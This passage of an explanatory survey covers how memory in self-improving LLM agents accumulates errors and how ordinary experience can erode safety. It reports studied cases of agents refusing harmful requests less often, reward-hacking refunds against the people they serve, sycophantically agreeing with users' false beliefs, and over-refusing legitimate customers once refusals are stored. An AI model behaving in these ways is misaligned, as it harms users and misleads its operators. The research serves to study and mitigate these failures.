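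Xiong and colleagues explain this by what they call experience-following, an agent's tendency to produce output similar to a retrieved record's when the new task closely resembles the recorded one. They saw the same tendency with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It is useful when the record is right, but when the record is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may save it again, which they call error propagation.

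To measure the effect of the errors alone, they let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced each recorded path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When it saved every record, or only those a model approved, the gap between its performance with its own records and with the correct paths widened as it completed more tasks. With the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records. Among the new failures that Lee and colleagues could link to memory in newer systems, the most common cause was that the agent had followed an item that was incorrect.

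### How errors feed on themselves

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, offer a simple model of this feedback. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent fails a task with probability $e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$, where $e_0$ is its failure rate with a clean store and $\kappa$ measures how much bad memories raise it. A judge accepts failed attempts with probability $\ell$ and successful ones with probability $s$. Among newly accepted memories, the share that are wrong is

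$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1 - e(p))\,s}$$

Suppose that with a clean store the agent fails 40 tasks in 100, and that the judge accepts half of the failures and 90% of the successes. The store gains 20 wrong memories and 54 right ones, so 27% of the new memories are wrong. For an agent that writes database queries, the researchers measured $\kappa$ at about 0.38. At that value, a store that is 27% wrong raises the failure rate from 40% to 50%, and 36% of the next batch of memories are wrong. Both rates level off when 41% of trusted memories are wrong and the agent fails 56% of its tasks. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the share of wrong memories keeps rising until every trusted memory is wrong.

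A company can break this cycle by lowering $\ell$, but its agents seldom have the correct answers to check against. When Asadolahi and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4 mini approved 54%. Using another company's model as the grader helped little. GPT-5.4's grades of Haiku's answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with whether the answers were correct, and its errors tended to fall on the same answers as Haiku's. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached 0.76, and its errors had almost no relation to Haiku's.

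Self-graded memory can still be better than none. The database agent got 54.0% of its queries right with self-graded memory and 52.4% without memory, and ReasoningBank also helped despite its unreliable judge. The model above compares a corrupted store with a clean one, rather than with no memory. A store with many errors may still contain enough good examples to be useful.

### Deleting records that don't help

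Some correct records still make poor examples. A customer whose account is locked may describe the problem in almost the same words as the customer in March, but the March repair won't help her. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, where a record's task resembles the new one but its solution gives the agent little to follow.

They tested three ways of removing records. Deletion by use removes any record that the agent has rarely or never retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks. Deletion by results removes a record if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and did poorly, on average, on those tasks. A combined policy applies both rules. The table shows each agent's accuracy in percent, with the final number of records in brackets.

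| Judge and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Correct answers, by use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Correct answers, by results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Correct answers, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Model's judgement, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
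| Model's judgement, by use | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Model's judgement, by results | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Model's judgement, combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Deletion by use shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It needs no judge because it only counts retrievals. Deletion by results improved all three agents when the judge had the correct answers. With a model as judge, it lowered the network agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, because the judge's mistakes now affected which records were deleted as well as which were added. Even with a perfect judge, this method can underrate a record that the agent retrieves mostly for hard cases, because the record's average will be low for the same reason that the thorough fix looked worse than the quick one.

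### Rewriting correct solutions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that even a store built entirely from correct solutions isn't safe from errors if a model keeps rewriting it. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The puzzles came in six families, such as "keep only the objects inside the frame" and "change only the largest object".

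The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They showed the model one puzzle at a time with its correct solution, and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 used these lessons to attempt the same 19 puzzles and solved ten, or 53%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says the model failed 54%.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single pass, it solved 18.

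That contrast is probably too stark. Over ten repetitions, lessons written in one pass averaged 70.0% and lessons updated puzzle by puzzle averaged 55.8%, a gap of 14 points rather than 42. The starting score of 100% may also be partly luck, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had solved. A fairer test used 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least half the time without memory. On these, the model averaged 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

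After the first round, the average had barely moved, but the model now failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. To keep that average, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made it succeed more consistently on puzzles they fitted and fail more consistently on those they didn't, a change the average alone would not show.

### Comparing lessons with the records behind them

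As a control, Zhang and colleagues showed the model the earlier puzzles and their solutions instead of the lessons, then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same six families. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the earlier puzzles and solutions in its context. With the lessons written from those solutions, it solved 43.2% after 400 updates. The lessons still helped slightly, but they had lost most of the useful information in the solutions.

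On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with a log of past attempts. It succeeded 79% of the time with lessons from ACE, 65% with lessons from AWM and 58% with lessons from Dynamic Cheatsheet. The log kept the attempts separate, whereas the three systems had a model merge them. It wasn't entirely raw, though, because it held a summary of each attempt. Results were more mixed in AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE (74%) than with any version of the log.

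To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could do when updating its puzzle lessons.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
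| Keep the solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the most harmful single step, but the table supports this less clearly than they suggest. Forbidding rewriting and changing nothing else recovered only 7 of the 33 points, and the 43.2% figure varied by about 7 points between runs. Hiding the old lessons from the model recovered another 20. A flawed early lesson may therefore do much of its damage by influencing later lessons. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related problem it calls self-consistency bias, where a claim that is already wrong survives repeated rewriting.

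Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical fix, because the model then writes the same ones repeatedly. When it received eight puzzles per update, the store of lessons eventually outgrew the context window, and accuracy was no better than with the old lessons in view. Waiting for more evidence before each update helped somewhat. With 32 puzzles per update, a model allowed to rewrite its lessons reached 59.0% accuracy.

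### How a good lesson goes wrong

One cause is that the model groups different kinds of cases together. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 choose what to keep, it needed 71 steps and 568 examples before its store covered all six puzzle families. A model that must write a lesson after every batch has to start long before then. One of the resulting lessons began with objects inside a frame, then added a search for matching shapes from a second family and a colouring step from a third, a combination that no puzzle in the set followed.

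Another cause is that rewriting can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. The March note applied to customers who had just changed their email address, but a rewrite could shorten it to "run the sync tool when login fails." In the household tasks, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. Rewriting can also drop limits that people set on purpose. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a test in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions on using it. The review suggests that rewriting causes such losses more than shortening does, since replacing old tool results with placeholders shortened an agent's context without reducing its success rate.

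Lessons can also fit past cases too closely. After many updates on puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed simple variations. In another run, after ten rounds on the 19 mixed puzzles, the store held a single lesson about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. It solved all ten test grids without memory but none with the lesson, which led it to look for a frame and hollow out what was inside.

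### Newer models with control over their notes

A stronger model might avoid these mistakes if it could manage its memory freely. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models a general programming harness and their highest reasoning settings, and let them inspect, revise or delete anything in the store. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
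|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models ended below their best score. According to the paper's caption, each fell to its no-memory level or lower, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it. Some of the decline would appear even if memory had no lasting effect, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be lucky. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory, and its final score was five puzzles below. That final score is more worrying, because GPT-5.5 had the least to gain from notes and still did worse with them.

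A long context doesn't explain the decline. Padding prompts to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. In another test, a solver with badly degraded lessons rose from 47.9% to 66.3% after an automatic method improved its instructions, largely because it was now instructed to treat the lessons as tentative and ignore them if they conflicted with the examples.

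This decline doesn't always happen. Anthropic's wiki of company documents improved as Claude spent more sessions on it, perhaps because each session added facts from documents the wiki hadn't yet covered. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, the model had to infer general rules, and each new case gave it a reason to change rules that already worked.

### A deleted lesson that comes back

Suppose the support agent's store contains the lesson "for any login failure, send a password reset before running the sync tool". The reset is useless, but agents follow the lesson, and most of their repairs succeed because of the sync tool. An engineer deletes the lesson. A model then reads 50 recent successful repairs, sees that nearly all of them began with a password reset, and writes the lesson again. The model cannot tell from successful outcomes which of the two actions mattered, a difficulty known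 as the credit assignment problem.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A lesson shapes what an agent does, the record of that work goes into the store, and a model infers the same error from the record. The new lesson needn't be a copy of the old one, and the model that writes it may never have seen the old one. The probability that a single attempt to write a lesson completes this cycle is the product of three factors:

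$$q \cdot \alpha \cdot \eta$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model reads records made under a faulty lesson, $\alpha$ is the probability that it then writes a faulty lesson, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system saves the result. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability that all three happen is 18%. A developer can lower $q$ by leaving out the affected records, may lower $\alpha$ by providing better evidence, and can lower $\eta$ by checking lessons before saving them. Deleting the original lesson doesn't lower any of these probabilities for records that already exist.

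The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. They then looked at new lessons that a model had written from records made while earlier lessons were in use. In most of the six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if at least one of those earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

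This association has another plausible explanation. A good lesson may be flagged just because the agent retrieves it mainly for difficult tasks. Lessons descended from it would probably be retrieved for the same kind of task and flagged too. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they say they haven't rechecked the totals against the original logs. To show that errors return this way, someone would have to plant a faulty lesson, delete it, and compare how often it reappears with how often it arises in a store that never contained it.

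### Keeping the record and discarding the lesson

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and their outcomes but never saves a lesson, so $\eta$ is zero. After a warm-up period, it usually handles a new task as follows:

1. The system finds up to ten similar past tasks and looks up how the agent used its experience on each, and with what result.
2. It chooses one of four ways to use experience this time: show the agent past records directly, have a model extract useful actions from successes, have it write a plan from successes, or have it write warnings from failures.
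3. It retrieves about five suitable records and, if necessary, has the model write the guidance.
4. The agent does the task.
5. The system saves the trajectory and the outcome, and discards the guidance.

The choice in step 2 balances what has worked against what the agent has seldom tried. Each option $\mu$ gets the score

$$\hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

where $\hat r(\mu)$ is the option's average reward on the similar tasks, minus a small charge for any extra model call. $N$ is the number of similar tasks, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used this option, and $c$ is 0.5. In the paper's illustration, writing warnings has an average of 0.65 from two of ten tasks and scores $0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19$. Extracting actions has an average of 0.10 from four tasks and scores $0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48$, so the system writes warnings.

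Wang and colleagues tested this with each of three openly available models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rate on new tasks was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both trajectories and lessons. Stored lessons were still better than no memory, which averaged about 41%. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average, because it often used records directly.

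Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma 4, which was the strongest of the three models when run without memory. On household tasks, Reflexion scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence 97.3%. On science experiments, storing both trajectories and lessons scored 56.3%, against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. These differences are small, but they are consistent with another test, in which the researchers changed the system only by saving the guidance instead of discarding it. This lowered the success rate of the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, by 28 points on household tasks and 12 on shopping. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 3 and 7 points. Stored lessons may do less harm to more capable models, though the puzzle results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the harm doesn't disappear.

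That test is good evidence against saving every lesson, but it doesn't show that error reproduction caused the harm, because a bad lesson can also do harm simply by being retrieved repeatedly. Anti-Persistence also doesn't fully prevent errors from feeding back into later lessons. The temporary guidance affects what the agent does, the trajectory records those actions, and a model may draw the same conclusion from them next time. At the support desk, for example, the records of 50 unnecessary password resets would remain.

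### Can an agent rely on raw records alone?

Zhang and colleagues accept that storing raw records is not a permanent solution. The records grow without limit, and applying experience to a new kind of problem requires some abstraction.

The store's growth is the easier of these objections to meet. The health agent did better with 248 well-chosen records than with 1,012, and in the puzzle experiments a model that could delete lessons but not rewrite them did better than one that could do neither. A developer can therefore keep a store small without having a model rewrite it. Retrieval is still difficult because agents can't read a year's records before every task, and reading more records doesn't always help them. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved trajectories from five to ten, success on household tasks fell from 96.0% to 91.3%.

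The objection about transfer is stronger. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeating a past task, solving a new variation of it, and applying what the two have in common to a different kind of task. In the puzzle experiments, raw records worked well on new variations from familiar families. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the third, harder case. A programming agent attempted tasks from six benchmarks, and on each it could use only memories from the other five. Given three tries per task, the agent with GPT-5 mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with trajectories and 56.0% with short general insights.

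Trajectories lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks. On command-line tasks, they lowered it from 31.5% to 27.0%, while insights raised it to 36.0%. Kim and colleagues found that the agent benefited mostly from general working habits, such as inspecting a program's interface first and checking the result afterwards, and that the details in trajectories could distract it. Overall, insights beat trajectories by about 13 tasks in just under 500, which is suggestive but not a large difference.

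These results are compatible with the failures that Zhang and colleagues found, because the lessons were written and updated differently. Kim and colleagues had a model write each insight from one attempt, and nothing rewrote it afterwards. ReasoningBank, whose strategic lessons also beat whole trajectories, only adds entries. In both cases, a bad lesson does not alter the others. In the experiments with the worst declines, a model had to merge each new case into lessons it had already rewritten many times, without going back to the earlier cases. Anthropic's dreaming falls somewhere in between, because the model rewrites lessons but can check them against the session transcripts.

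A sensible compromise would be to keep the trajectories, write lessons from them when there is enough evidence, and return to the trajectories when a lesson needs changing. This loses some of the efficiency that makes lessons attractive. Anti-Persistence loses more, because the agent has to work out even a reliable rule again each time it needs it.

Wang and colleagues saved only lessons that GPT-5.5 had approved. In a store made up of lessons, this raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers don't report how much these results varied between runs. Still, a lesson approved by a strong model can leave the agent worse off than if it had gone back to the records.

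## Can experience from harmless work make an agent less safe?

An agent can become less safe even when every record in its store is accurate and comes from harmless work. Suppose the support agent has saved 500 successful account repairs, all for genuine customers. A man then asks it to change the email address on his former wife's account so that he can read her messages. The store has plenty of advice on how to change an address but none on when to refuse.

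In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's learning from its own experience changes it in unintended ways that lead to harm. This can happen without an attacker.

### Seven models before and after ordinary work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from benign tasks, 812 on WebArena's simulated websites and 269 in a simulated household. They stored this experience with AWM and retrieved the three most relevant items at each step. The models' weights stayed fixed.

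The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks from three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 browser tasks, including click fraud and fake identities. The researchers also used 657 risky web cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent acted unsafely before and after it gained experience.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
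|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose. Claude's increase on BrowserART is six more tasks out of 100, which could be luck on its own, but luck is a poor explanation for all 21 increases. The increases vary a lot in size. On Agent-SafetyBench, four of the seven models got worse by less than three points.

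Agents that used ReasoningBank to keep learning during the test showed a similar decline in safety. Most of the decline came early, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

### Why harmless records have this effect

Adding memories also makes the prompt longer, which can itself change how a model behaves. To check whether length was the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved lessons from five of the models and lengthened the system instructions by the lessons' average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o acted unsafely on 37% of tasks without memory, 51% with ReasoningBank's lessons and 38% with the longer instructions. With the longer instructions, all five models stayed within three percentage points of their rates without memory.

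The control may make added length look slightly safer than it is, because GPT-4o's extra text included clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. In the household test, Claude acted unsafely less often with the longer instructions (26.8%) than it had at the start (30.1%). Lessons from unrelated tasks would have been a more neutral filler. Still, length alone clearly doesn't explain the decline in safety.

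Zhao and colleagues argue that the lessons show an agent how to act but seldom when to refuse. In one example, the household agent is told to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. The lessons it retrieves are to locate the target object first, focus on the main goal and avoid distractions. This advice is sensible for most chores, but it includes no warning that water and electricity are dangerous together. Harmless work never calls for a refusal, so the store contains no examples of one. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe.

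Three annotators also examined cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these to the procedures in the lessons. But in 18% to 39% of the cases in the household test, depending on the model, the response became unsafe because the lessons helped the agent format its plan correctly. Without the lessons, formatting errors rather than caution had stopped the agent from completing the harmful task, so memory made it more dangerous without making it more willing to do harm.

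Saving refusals too is a partial remedy. The researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' harmless work and controlled which records of the harmful tasks were stored. When they stored only records of the agent carrying out these tasks, GPT-4o became steadily less safe. Storing refusals, with or without those records, prevented much of this decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it began refusing some of them. A saved record of turning away the former husband might lead the support agent to turn away a woman who has changed her surname.

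Harmless experience seems to do much less damage when the later tasks are harmless too. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing reusable skills, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Agents that had practised only on benign tasks did something harmful in an average of 1.5% of new benign tasks. When half of the practice tasks were malicious, the rate was 13.1%. However, in a separate test of two of the combinations, harm averaged 16% before any malicious practice, which is harder to reconcile with the low rate in the main test. Taken with the results of Zhao and colleagues, the 1.5% figure suggests that ordinary work rarely makes an agent cause harm unprompted, and that the danger lies mainly in how it responds to harmful requests.

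### A coding agent that refused less

Shao and colleagues report the largest decline in refusals. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs, such as viruses and spyware, from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context.

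Refusals fell from 159 requests to 87, while successful attacks rose by less, from one request (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). The remaining 40 responses were neither refusals nor successes. The grading scale has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant, incomplete or only partly malicious. So the agent often stopped refusing without producing working malicious code, though a persistent user might get further on a second try.

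The experiment tested one model with one set of strategies. It had no control prompt of the same length, so some of the drop in refusals could come from the longer prompt. An instruction to treat the memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%, which suggests that the agent had been giving its strategies too much authority. Even with that instruction, the agent refused far less often than it had without the strategies.

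A related experiment produced a similar decline by changing the agent's procedure instead of its notes. An optimiser adjusted a group of agents to do better on ordinary programming problems, and the resulting procedure was to generate three answers and combine them. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after this apparently harmless change. The combining step tended to select the more detailed answer. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only simulated this by printing a message.

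### Refunds that earn praise

Suppose the support agent saves each customer's rating along with its own actions. Customers who get refunds give five stars, and those who get an explanation of the refund policy give three. The agent learns that refunds lead to success and starts offering them to people who only wanted to reset a password. Shao and colleagues use a similar refund example to illustrate what they call deployment-time reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut in its memory that scores well but works against the people it is supposed to serve.

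This error differs from the confounding that can make a log misleading, because it can occur even when the agent correctly estimates how much refunds raise ratings. The ratings leave out what refunds cost the company, so collecting more of them would only make the agent more confident in the wrong policy.

To test for this, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had earned good feedback, and the agent recommended them again to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases and never did so without the memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least.

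The researchers designed these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the high rates across the 40 cases show that strong models will follow one, but don't measure how often real work produces one. In a simulation closer to real work, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history by serving simulated customers for 100 rounds. Researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. With only ten requests per test and a single run described, the exact timing means little, but the logs make it plausible that one rewarded mistake can set off such a change.

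Feedback from other simulated users has had a similar effect. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions about matters such as health and finance over three rounds and saved each answer to memory. In one condition, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 85% to 89% with this feedback and fell from 84% to 81% without it. The starting rates were high because the researchers had already put misleading entries in the agents' memory, so the experiment tested the effect of adding biased feedback to bad memories.

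A record can also become unsafe when an agent applies it too widely. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that success in one case is evidence that an action was useful, but doesn't authorise repeating it elsewhere. For example, a manager may approve an exceptional refund for one customer. The refund may be proper and the record of it true, but the record becomes a problem when an agent summarises it as "refunds resolve complaints about outages" and acts on that summary without asking the manager.

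### The same decline in the weights

Training can erode refusals in much the same way. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method where a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and receives rewards based partly on whether its solutions work. All the models they tested became less safe, even though the method requires no harmful material. When the researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and checked them every ten steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation.

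Some of these were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so they had less safety to lose. But an agent trained to operate a computer also lost safe behaviour that it clearly had. Before practising on tasks it generated for itself, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

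This looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at refusing because the new training doesn't exercise refusal. The decline occurred even with Absolute-Zero, which trains a model on its own attempts. A short round of safety training afterward raised one evolved model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user approval making a model behave worse is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 for ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so it agreed with and flattered users when it should have corrected them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April,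 changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Say an honest correction scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total reward, the correction wins:

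$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.66$$

If approval counts for half the score, the correction scores 0.70 and the flattery 0.75, so training now favours flattery. Neither signal has changed, and ratings may still help catch replies that went wrong.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later said that was the wrong decision.

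The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What later research found about approval

A model trained on people's choices would learn to flatter if people generally preferred flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference that varied between datasets. They compared pairs of replies in three datasets of human judgements and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in a dataset from paid workers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people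 in five countries.

Much of this preference concerned claims where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena still favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters resemble ChatGPT's users more closely than the other groups do, so the result fits OpenAI's account. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the preference would produce.

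Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, some with rules that emphasised a value and some with rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap was small but still growing, and it appeared for all 20 values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

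### Do remembered details make a model more agreeable?

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training, because of information about the user in its memory. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, or a memory profile based on it, and asked them for advice on personal dilemmas.

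With a memory profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change, but Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. It also became 15% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so not all of the effect comes from having information about the user.

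Bhattacharjee and colleagues used better controls, but their users were fictional. They gave 14 models messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while adding someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell to 2.4 points when a long, unrelated technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

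Memory products can have a much larger effect. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. They then asked a related question by itself, after the full conversation, or with the memories that a commercial service had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly without the conversation or memories.

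| What GPT-5.2 read | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation contains the same mistaken belief, so the way the services compress the conversation must matter. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction that saves the user's claims but drops the assistant's corrections. At the support desk, a customer might insist that the company owes her a refund, and the agent might explain why it doesn't. If the store keeps only "customer is owed a refund", the next agent will start with her claim and without the explanation.

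Further tests support this explanation. With Mem0, the rate of switching on moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant in the original conversation was critical (42.1%) or supportive (43.7%), as expected if Mem0 discards what the assistant says. When the user accepted the correction, switching fell to 6.9%. Memories of correct beliefs also helped the model fix its own wrong answers. The prompt used to present the memories had some effect too, so extraction isn't the only cause.

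Memory creates another opportunity for false agreement. A user may refer to something the assistant supposedly remembers, and the assistant may agree even though its store contains no record of it. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-level sycophancy. For example, a customer could say "as you promised last week" and receive a refund that no agent promised.

### Older models and artificial memories

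Most of these experiments used models that developers had replaced by late 2026, but some newer models still have the problem. Profiles had only small effects on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Mem0, however, GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5.1, gave in on 41% of moral questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 40.2%, up from 1.6% with the full conversation. A good record without memory is weak evidence that an agent will stay safe with it, since the coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals had started with a refusal rate of 99.4%.

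The artificial memories probably exaggerate the effect in some ways. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories per moral question, all from a conversation about the user's mistake. A real customer's store would hold many other facts, and the mistaken belief might never come up. But similarity search tends to find exactly the memory that matches the question, so a larger store offers only limited protection.

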